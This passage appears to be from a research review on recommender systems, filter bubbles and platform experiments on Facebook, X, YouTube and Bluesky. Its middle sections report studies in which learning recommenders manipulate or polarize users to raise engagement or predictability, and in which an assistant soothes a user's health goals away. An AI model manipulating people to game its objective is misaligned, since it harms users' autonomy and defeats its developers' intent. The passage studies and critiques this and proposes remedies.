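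The two studies also differ in the size of the effects they found. SpectralCF and BPR made users moderately more similar in the 2025 study but were among the three algorithms that more than doubled similarity in the 2026 study. The later study selected customers differently and retrained on up to a year of recent data instead of four months. Either change might explain the difference, so one simulation's ranking of algorithms is weak evidence of how they would behave on a real platform.

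The rise in collective concentration on Amazon is more convincing than the decline in individual diversity. Concentration grew faster at first when adoption was higher, a difference the recommender could explain. But the most dramatic figures assume that people always follow recommendations, and the model leaves out prices, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty.

### Records of real listening

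*Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) provides data for checking some of these assumptions. It analyses a year of listening by 8,639 subscribers to Deezer, a French music service, and separates songs that people chose themselves from songs suggested by an algorithm or by Deezer's editors. Algorithms supplied 14 percent of plays and editors another 7 percent. On this evidence, an adoption rate of 0.2 is much closer to ordinary music listening than a rate of 1.

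The study measured repetition by dividing the number of different songs a person played by their total number of plays. This ratio fell as people listened more, even among the 62 percent of subscribers who chose almost everything themselves. That pattern supports the suspicion that much of the simulated decline would happen without a recommender. The subscribers who chose almost everything themselves also repeated songs the most, with an average ratio of 0.28, compared with 0.39 for people who relied mainly on algorithms.

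Deezer's algorithms did not favour the most popular artists either. They supplied 14 percent of all plays but only 9 percent of plays for the 73 most popular artists, while the editors' choices leaned towards popular artists. Villermet and colleagues prefer the term "filter niches" because the relation between recommendations and diversity varied with the type of listener.

Anderson and colleagues seem to have found that the vast majority of Spotify listeners chose more varied songs for themselves than they heard from algorithmic and editorial sources. The study used the records of more than 100 million listeners. It placed songs that often appear in the same playlists close together on a kind of map, then measured how widely each person's listening was spread across it. People whose listening became more diverse over a year also moved towards choosing their own music.

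The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. A playlist of 50 new techno tracks would score as diverse in the Deezer study because no track repeats, but the tracks are all close together on Spotify's map. A recommender can therefore reduce repetition while keeping a listener within one style.

Neither study shows that recommendations caused the difference. As Anderson and colleagues note, people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change. *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) found that users of streaming platforms had more diverse tastes in music, films and especially television than similar people who didn't use them. But a platform also gives people a much larger catalogue, which could broaden what they watch and hear even if its recommender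 narrows it.

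## How a system can gain by changing its users

In the simulations of narrowing, recommenders changed what people saw mostly as a by-product of retraining. But a recommender can also improve its score by changing people. If developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks, it can do better by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. It might make them easier to predict by driving away people with unusual tastes or changing what the others want. This is steering in the sense used in performative prediction, and some learning algorithms learn to do it even though nobody intended them to.

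### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues trace the problem to developers giving an algorithm a goal, such as accuracy, without specifying which ways of reaching it are acceptable. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the algorithm's score. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner does perform it more often than chance.

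A system on a news site has an incentive to drive moderates away whenever they are harder to predict than partisans. Training that scores only whether each prediction was right, and ignores who returns the next day, does not reveal this incentive to the learner. Training that compares results over several weeks could. Even then, the system may not learn to drive moderates away, because it may be too hard to work out which articles make them leave.

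An engineer can reveal an incentive by changing only the training procedure, not the goal. Krueger and colleagues built simple tests to show this.

### A test with two numbers

In the first test, a learner with no inputs must predict two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at each step. Both have a mean of 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden switch is on and 0 when it is off. The loss is the squared error, so the intended solution is to predict 0 for both. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the switch is off at the next step, so y₁ is certain to be 0.

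If σ² is 1, the expected errors are as follows:

| Prediction for y₂ | Error on y₂ | Error on y₁ at the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

A learner that always predicts slightly too much for y₂ thus reduces its total loss by more than a third.

Ordinary gradient descent does not account for this gain because its updates leave out the prediction's effect on the next y₁. It adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the loss just measured, which on average moves the prediction for y₂ back towards 0.

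Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, a common technique for training many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Some learners stray above 0.5 by chance. Their later losses are lower because y₁ has become predictable, so the outer loop tends to copy them. Learners without the outer loop almost never exploited the switch, but large populations with frequent copying often did, although the loss function was the same.

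The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next reward by one point. The designers want the learner to maximize only its present reward, so it should always defect. Population-based training again produced learners that cooperated.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop. A learner that mostly repeats its actions will usually have cooperated on the previous step if it cooperates now. The bonus for the earlier cooperation then arrives with the current action, and Q-learning wrongly credits it to that action. This happened only under particular starting conditions, and Q-learning always defected without them. Still, it shows that setting the weight on future rewards to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted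 behaviour.

### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that turns off the switch then makes y₁ predictable for the next learner in that copy but gains nothing itself, so the outer loop does not favour it. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

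The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and a small neural network's prediction of what that user will click on determines the top article. Seeing that article makes that type of user more interested in similar articles. The more the top article interests users, the more likely they are to return.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. Krueger and colleagues built drift into this site, so the evidence comes from comparing learners with the same accuracy. Those with the outer loop caused more drift than those without it once accuracy passed 60 percent, but less below that level. The results also depended on the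 audience changing faster than individual interests.

Rotating learners among copies of the simulated news site failed as a remedy. The copies began with the same users but soon diverged, so a learner that moved to a new copy faced users for whom different predictions were best. Rotation mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and left the drift about the same when there was one. It would probably be even harder to apply to real groups of users, which differ from the start.

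A company can have an outer loop without calling it one. If a platform tries several versions of its recommender on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the version with the most engagement in the last week, it is selecting partly for how each version changed its users. The effect might be weak with only a few versions, since the tests needed large populations of models to produce the behaviour reliably.

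### Recommenders that plan ahead

An outer loop finds long-term gains by selecting among behaviors that arose by chance, whereas reinforcement learning directly trains a system to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, note that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendations. When the reward is engagement, the system can sometimes increase it by changing a user's opinions, which the paper calls user tampering.

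In their terms, tampering is learnable if recommendations can affect a user's interests in a way that raises later rewards. A system exploits tampering if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests. Researchers can simulate such a world but can't observe it on a real platform.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning system recommends 30 articles to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75 percent. This rule greatly simplifies research that found exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

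The system learned a strategy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer the user's politics. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists, whom the system could not usefully polarize, mostly got centrist articles. The same phases appeared with users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

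Such a strategy gets more clicks only if the session is long enough. Suppose showing a user eight right-wing articles raises the click rate on left-wing ones from 40 to 75 percent. Over 30 recommendations, showing only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average, while starting with the eight right-wing articles gets 17.3. Over 10 recommendations, the averages are 4 and 2.3. The two strategies do equally well at about 15 recommendations.

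In the simulation, tampering brought little extra reward. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, and then recommended only the source with the best click rate, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs produced the tampering strategy even though a safer one was almost as good. The small difference also suggests that a platform might be able to give up tampering without losing much reward. However, the crude rule also polarizes users a little, because its random phase includes about three articles from the opposing side.

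*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards, is an unreliable remedy. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but showing him one would turn him into a believer who does. The system loses 100 points for the first and gains 100 for each later one, so influencing Bob brings a net gain only from the third step. A shorter horizon would protect him. With clickbait, the gain comes first and the loss of trust later, so a system avoids it only if its horizon is long enough to include that loss. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

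### Predicting preference shifts before deployment

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a different approach. Developers estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before deploying it, and train it to avoid changes they have no reason to trust. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model of users on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model infers preferences from choices, using an assumed formula for how people choose.
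2. Let the new recommender interact with this model and follow how the simulated preferences change.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the developers consider unlikely to be harmful. The paper uses two: no change from the initial preferences, and the "natural" changes that would occur if a recommender picked items at random.
4. Train the recommender to maximize the sum of three scores. They measure how well the items people choose fit their current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed naturally.

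For example, if a recommender turned a cooking enthusiast into a gambler, gambling videos would do well on the first score and badly on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table gives the average total for each score.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
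| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system achieved the most engagement by changing users so that their choices were more predictable. Judged by the users' original preferences, the choices it led them to make would have been worthless. The penalty prevented most of this. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this drop slight, but it is about 30 percent, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

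The penalized system's high sum is not strong evidence on its own, because the researchers trained the system to maximize that sum. Stronger evidence is that the method still worked when the system trained only on the learned model of users. In that case, the penalized system scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36 under users' true preferences. But the learned model had estimated the unpenalized system's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value. Estimates like this could help a developer choose the safer of two recommenders and still make the worse one look much less harmful than it is.

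The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would manipulate people. With real users, they could check the model's predictions of choices but not its estimates of preferences, which nobody can observe directly. Using random recommendations to represent natural change is also questionable, because a feed of random videos could itself influence people.

### When exposure strengthens tastes

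A recommender can amplify preferences without planning ahead. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, analyse a common design that describes each user and each item by a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score, s. The system predicts a click with probability σ(s), where σ is the logistic function, so a positive score means a probability above 50 percent. The researchers assume that exposure makes users a little more extreme than the system predicts:

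true probability − σ(s) = γ α r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 s e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence. The factor α is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps the true probability between 0 and 1. The drift r(s) has the same sign as s and shrinks at extreme scores, where people already have firm opinions.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, when the items are varied enough, the system stops updating only if it scores every item 0. This state is unstable, and from any other start, the numbers that describe the user grow in overall size with every expected update. In simulations, users came to like or dislike almost every item with near certainty. A user interested in a rare type of problematic content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1 percent of the items, because milder items led to it.

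For an item with a score of 0.5 and a user with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a click rate of 62 percent, but the true rate is 79 percent. If the system corrects its prediction to 79 percent, the true rate rises to 85 percent, and after the next correction to 86 percent. The prediction never reaches the true rate because the model is built on the assumption that the true rate is always higher, so the proof largely restates that assumption. Even without a stable point, the increases in this example soon become small.

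Different assumptions about users lead to different results. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) uses a model like that of Jiang and colleagues, in which interest can grow without limit, and finds that some kinds of random noise in people's interests prevent this growth. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) considers people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. It cites surveys that found strategic behaviour among real users, as well as psychological models in which opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. If many people behave like this, simulations that assume passive users exaggerate the drift.

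### What is known about deployed systems

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues observed that nobody had yet measured how much systems manipulate users' preferences in practice. Experiments on real platforms provide some indirect evidence.

Kalimeris and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook with users who had a high exposure to borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. Over a quarter of the videos these users saw in a week probably contained it. For three weeks, the researchers cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth of their usual value for 37,000 users and left another 37,000 as a comparison group. The first group saw progressively fewer of these videos and interacted with content up to 2 percent more. Apparently, the recommender had been showing them too much of this material even for maximizing engagement. But the experiment measured only views and interactions,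 so it can't show whether the earlier exposure had changed anyone's tastes.

A newer experiment shows how hard it is to separate a change in tastes from a change in exposure. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to use it less at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterward.

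Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some people too little celebrity content to collect data on whether they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more. On this account, the campaign changed people's exposure without changing their tastes. The researchers cite later changes in the mix of videos and differences between users who had previously seen more or less of this content. But someone who acquired a taste for celebrity videos during the campaign would click on the same videos as someone who had always had it. Also, the platform's staff started the campaign, so it isn't an example of an algorithm learning to change people because doing so raised its reward.

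Real users may also be less suggestible than simulated ones. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West) contrasts two kinds of research on extreme content. Programs that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false material, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as links on other websites.

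### Which influence is legitimate

Even with a perfect measure of preference shift, developers would not know which shifts to prevent, because some come from good arguments or evidence. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to stop those, so they try to hide from the algorithm the incentive to change people, rather than give it an incentive to keep people the same.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) model this problem by letting a person's reward function depend on their current state of mind. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, the assistant may do best by easing her worries about her health. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

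Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. The mathematics alone may not settle such cases. Suppose a system draws one person into a conspiracy theory and helps another out of a prejudice. Models of the two cases could have the same structure and numbers, yet most people would judge the cases very differently.

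The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any objections they had earlier |
| The person's at the start | Can lock people into their old views |
| That of the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
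| The person's at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often allows little except inaction |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| That of one state of mind the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to choose it |
| Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

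Recommenders that maximize long-term engagement resemble the first objective, and the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second. Even under the third, a system can gain by changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial wish would encourage him to become a poet, which would turn him into someone who no longer wants to be one.

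*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence instead. At each step, the method measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. The sum of these distances over a given period may not exceed a budget, and a second limit caps the shift in any one step. This would restrain a feed that kept moving someone towards shorter and more stimulating videos, but an excellent documentary could use up the budget just as quickly. The paper also acknowledges that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

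*Recommended Selves* (2026) draws on work that defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to serve the manipulator's ends. By this standard, an open argument is acceptable even if it completely changes someone's mind. Another question in the paper is whether people's behaviour fits their second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. Someone may watch videos for two hours every evening and wish they didn't want to. A recommender that learns only from viewing time has no record of that wish. In an experiment the paper cites, 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their own use and kept using those limits into the final weeks, even without an incentive.

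We could judge the assistant by asking people about their second-order desires, but these desires can change too. Once the assistant has soothed Alice's worries, she may no longer wish she wanted healthy food, and if anyone asked her then, she would say the assistant was doing a good job.

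## What experiments on real platforms show about filter bubbles

The fear that filter bubbles change people's politics combines four claims:

1. Narrowing: an algorithm shows people a smaller range of content than they would otherwise see.
2. Attitude change: the content people see changes what they think.
3. Feedback: people's changed behaviour alters what the algorithm shows them next.
4. Persistence: the effect remains after someone turns the algorithm off.

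A study can support one of these claims without bearing on the others. For example, studies that use automated accounts can measure narrowing but not attitude change, because the accounts have no attitudes. Experiments that randomly assign real people to different feeds can test attitude change, and a few also offer evidence on feedback and persistence.

### Bots that replace the viewer

Audits, which test a system from outside, can separate YouTube's recommendations from people's own tastes by removing the viewer's choice. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit by Brown and colleagues. They asked people to log in to their own accounts, start from a given video and keep clicking the recommendation in a fixed position for more than 20 steps. The recommendations matched people's politics only modestly, and they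 leaned slightly right of centre for everyone.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used bots to compare YouTube's recommendations with viewers' own choices. The bots first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube built up the same history. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had chosen, especially when those people were heavy consumers of partisan content.

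The experiment also tested how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the old history after about 30 videos. The homepage changed more slowly.

Haroon and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They ran 100,000 bots and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots started from real people's histories, so they are a better guide to what viewers encounter. But both studies came after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so neither can settle whether the older version led people to extremes.

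### When a language model orders the list

A different ranking method could create narrowing that audits don't find in YouTube's current system. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a summary of the last ten videos someone had watched and asked them to reorder the 30 videos that YouTube recommended next. The test used 9,848 overlapping sessions from the 2021 and 2022 viewing records of 97 real Americans. The main results concern right-leaning sessions, because there were few left-leaning ones.

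In YouTube's own order, a video that matched the viewer's politics had a 50 percent chance of ranking above one that didn't, which is what a random order would give. When the researchers' only instruction to the language models was to match the viewer's history, the chance rose to between 59 and 71 percent, depending on the model. The top of the list also became less politically diverse.

Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up, raising their share of the top five, weighted toward higher positions, from 20 to 35 percent. The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no significant increase. The researchers then added instructions to broaden the range of topics and viewpoints and to move conspiratorial and extreme videos down. These instructions reduced the share to 10–15 percent with all three models. They also removed most of the gain in relevance, but the lists were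 still at least about as relevant as YouTube's by the study's measures. Political diversity returned only to about YouTube's level.

The absolute shares are uncertain because one of the three models, GPT-4o-mini, also labelled the videos. Human judgments agreed with the label for only 62 percent of the videos it flagged as conspiratorial or extreme. Comparisons between rankings should be more reliable because the same labels apply to every ranking, although GPT-4o-mini's ranking may share the mistakes in its labels.

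The 50 percent figure for YouTube also concerns only the order of 30 videos that YouTube had already selected. It could still be 50 percent if 25 of those 30 matched the viewer's politics. And because nobody used the reordered lists, the study can't show whether people would have clicked on the videos at the top or changed their minds.

### Slanted recommendations and political opinions

Liu, Baum and colleagues tested attitude change on a video site that they built to resemble YouTube. They filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage and used YouTube's actual recommendations as their raw material. The experiment worked as follows:

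1. Participants answered questions about their political views.
2. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a first video and one of two recommendation systems.
3. After each video, the site offered four more. The slanted system mostly offered videos from the same side as the last one, while the balanced system offered an equal mix of both sides.
4. After up to five videos, participants answered another survey.

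People could choose what to watch, as they would on YouTube, but they were randomly assigned to a recommendation system. Any average difference between the two groups therefore came from the recommendations. The slanted system also included a small feedback loop, since a person's choice of video determined the slant of the next four.

Across three experiments with 7,851 people, the recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they spent on the site, but had little effect on their opinions about the policies or their feelings about the other party. A later version of the study, from 2025, covers four experiments with nearly 9,000 people and reaches a similar conclusion.

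The slanted system was more one-sided than YouTube's, so the weak effect is not simply the result of too mild a slant. But the exposure lasted only one session, and someone who sees five videos about the minimum wage may respond very differently from someone who watches a political channel every day for years. The researchers write that their results do not rule out YouTube as a radicalizing force, because they did not test long-term exposure or its effects on especially susceptible people.

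### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

Guess and colleagues (2023) tested a much longer change in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, they randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users either to keep their algorithmic feed or to see posts in chronological order. The experiment lasted three months and included more than 20,000 people on each platform.

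People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. This suggests that Facebook's algorithm had narrowed people's feeds in some ways while filtering out some unreliable material. Yet the researchers detected no effect on political polarization, knowledge or other main attitudes.

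Bagchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed algorithm after the election, and that Guess and colleagues did not account for them. The people who kept the algorithmic feed therefore had an atypical version for part of the study. If that version showed them less misinformation than usual, the experiment would make Facebook's ordinary algorithm look better than it was.

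### Turning the algorithm on and off on X

All the participants in the Facebook experiment had already used the algorithm, so the researchers could study only the effect of removing it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help.

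The researchers recruited active US users in July 2023, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

At the start, 3,759 of these people used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 used the chronological one. The researchers treated each group as a separate experiment, comparing people who switched feeds with people who kept the one they had. The first experiment tested turning the algorithm off, and the second tested turning it on.

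The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. For political views, a positive number means a shift towards conservative positions or, on Ukraine, towards the Kremlin's position.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
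| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All views on policy and current events | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every measured outcome except partisanship and dislike of the other party, while turning it off had no significant effect on any outcome.

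An effect of 0.124 standard deviations is modest. It would move a person from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55 percent of it. Of those who turned the algorithm on, 25.2 percent considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who did not. Those who turned it on were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The changes seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

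Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect, though the study could easily have detected a reversal of 0.12. The half that tested this had three times as many people as the other, and its estimate for all political views, 0.017, has a margin of error of about 0.04. If turning the algorithm off undid the effect of turning it on, the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.141, almost three times the standard error of the sum, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry.

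### A conservative shift without a filter bubble

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was almost the same in both. Posts from news organizations made up 11.3 percent of the algorithmic feed and 26.7 percent of the chronological one, and posts from political activists made up 27.3 percent and 21.5 percent. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed.

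This doesn't quite fit the filter bubble theory. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3 percent of political posts in the algorithmic feed and 5.4 percent in the chronological one, so the feed Democrats had built by choosing whom to follow was more one-sided. The algorithm did favour activists from the user's own side, for Democrats and everyone else. But the overall shift in opinion came from a feed that leaned further to the right for both groups.

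Elon Musk's ownership may not be the whole reason for this tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company in 2022.

### How follows could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people began to follow while the algorithm was on, after it showed them posts from accounts they didn't already follow. Of the participants who turned the algorithm on, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect was strongest for conservative activists, and the number of people who followed liberal accounts or news outlets did not change significantly.

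A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so posts from these newly followed accounts would keep appearing after the algorithm was turned off. The researchers measured this by comparing both groups' chronological feeds, including those of people who were using the algorithm at the time. Conservative accounts supplied about 15 percent of the posts for people who had never turned the algorithm on and about 24 percent for people who had. This is direct evidence of feedback, since the algorithm changed people's behaviour, which then changed their feeds. But the evidence comes from a small subsample, and the true difference could be anywhere from 3 to 16 percentage points.

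The evidence for persistence is less direct, because nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The researchers inferred persistence from people who had used the algorithm before the study and did not change their follows or opinions when they stopped. Those people may have followed the accounts for other reasons.

Lasting follows may also explain only part of the effect on opinions. The share of people who followed a conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while the share who objected to the Trump investigations rose by 5.5 points. Some people seem to have changed their answers without starting to follow a conservative account, although the measure doesn't count new follows by people who already followed one. The changes in opinion might have lasted because people don't usually abandon a view when they stop seeing arguments for it.

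The two starting groups also differed. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

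### Why the Facebook result may not conflict

The results from Facebook and X seem to contradict each other, but they mostly concern different questions.

| | Facebook and Instagram | X |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Algorithm turned off | Algorithm turned on or off |
| Period | Three months around the 2020 election | Seven weeks in summer 2023 |
| Company's role | Cooperated with the researchers | None |
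| Participants | Over 20,000 on each platform | 4,965 active users from a survey panel |
| Political outcomes | Polarization, knowledge and other attitudes | Policy priorities, current events, partisanship and polarization |

In both studies, turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, and neither study found an effect on polarization. The only political effect came from turning the algorithm on, which nobody tested on Facebook or Instagram. If years of algorithmic recommendations had already influenced which pages and groups people followed on Facebook, a chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from those sources.

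Studies in which people leave a platform are consistent with this explanation, because people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation reduced reported votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook also changes how people spend their time and where they get their news, so the missing accounts may not be the cause.

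The other differences in the table could matter just as much. Opinions about a recent event, such as a new criminal investigation, are probably easier to change than feelings about a political party. X was also an unusually political platform, and its algorithm favoured one side. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might push some users left and others right, so the average effect could be zero even if many people had changed their views.

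### Experiments that rerank hostile posts

X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, so it is hard to know which changes affected opinions. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only one thing in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts up for some people and down for others.

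People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. This is strong evidence that exposure can change attitudes within days. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment doesn't show that X's own algorithm makes people dislike the other party. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect when people turned the whole algorithm on.

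Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes a larger and longer experiment, in which Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of nearly 10,000 volunteers on Facebook, X and Reddit over several months in 2024. They compared the platforms' usual feeds with five new versions. One added news from factual and politically varied sources. Another moved up posts that people from both parties approved of and moved down toxic ones.

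All five versions reduced dislike of the other party, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The largest was 0.044 standard deviations, and the study was too small to establish which version worked best. People spent less time on two of the platforms and more on X, and the researchers don't know why. Since the experiment lasted for months, the results probably don't depend on novelty. But the effects may still disappear when the old feed returns, so the experiment is weak evidence that they persist.

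The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so Brady and colleagues could control the entire algorithm. Northwestern University (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed maximized engagement, one was chronological, and one diversified the extremity of its posts. The diversified and chronological feeds exposed people to less contentious content, and people enjoyed using them.

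According to Northwestern University's *Detox for social media*, the engagement feed made people worse at judging what others consider normal. It contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. The algorithm's effect on exposure thus roughly doubled within weeks, probably because people's posts and reactions had changed. This is another reason to expect different results from studies conducted in 2020 and 2023.

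### Replies that teach the algorithm the wrong lesson

An algorithm that learns from engagement can show people more of something because they object to it. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about posts from their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Users slightly preferred the algorithmic feed's posts overall, but they were less likely to prefer the political posts it selected, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed.

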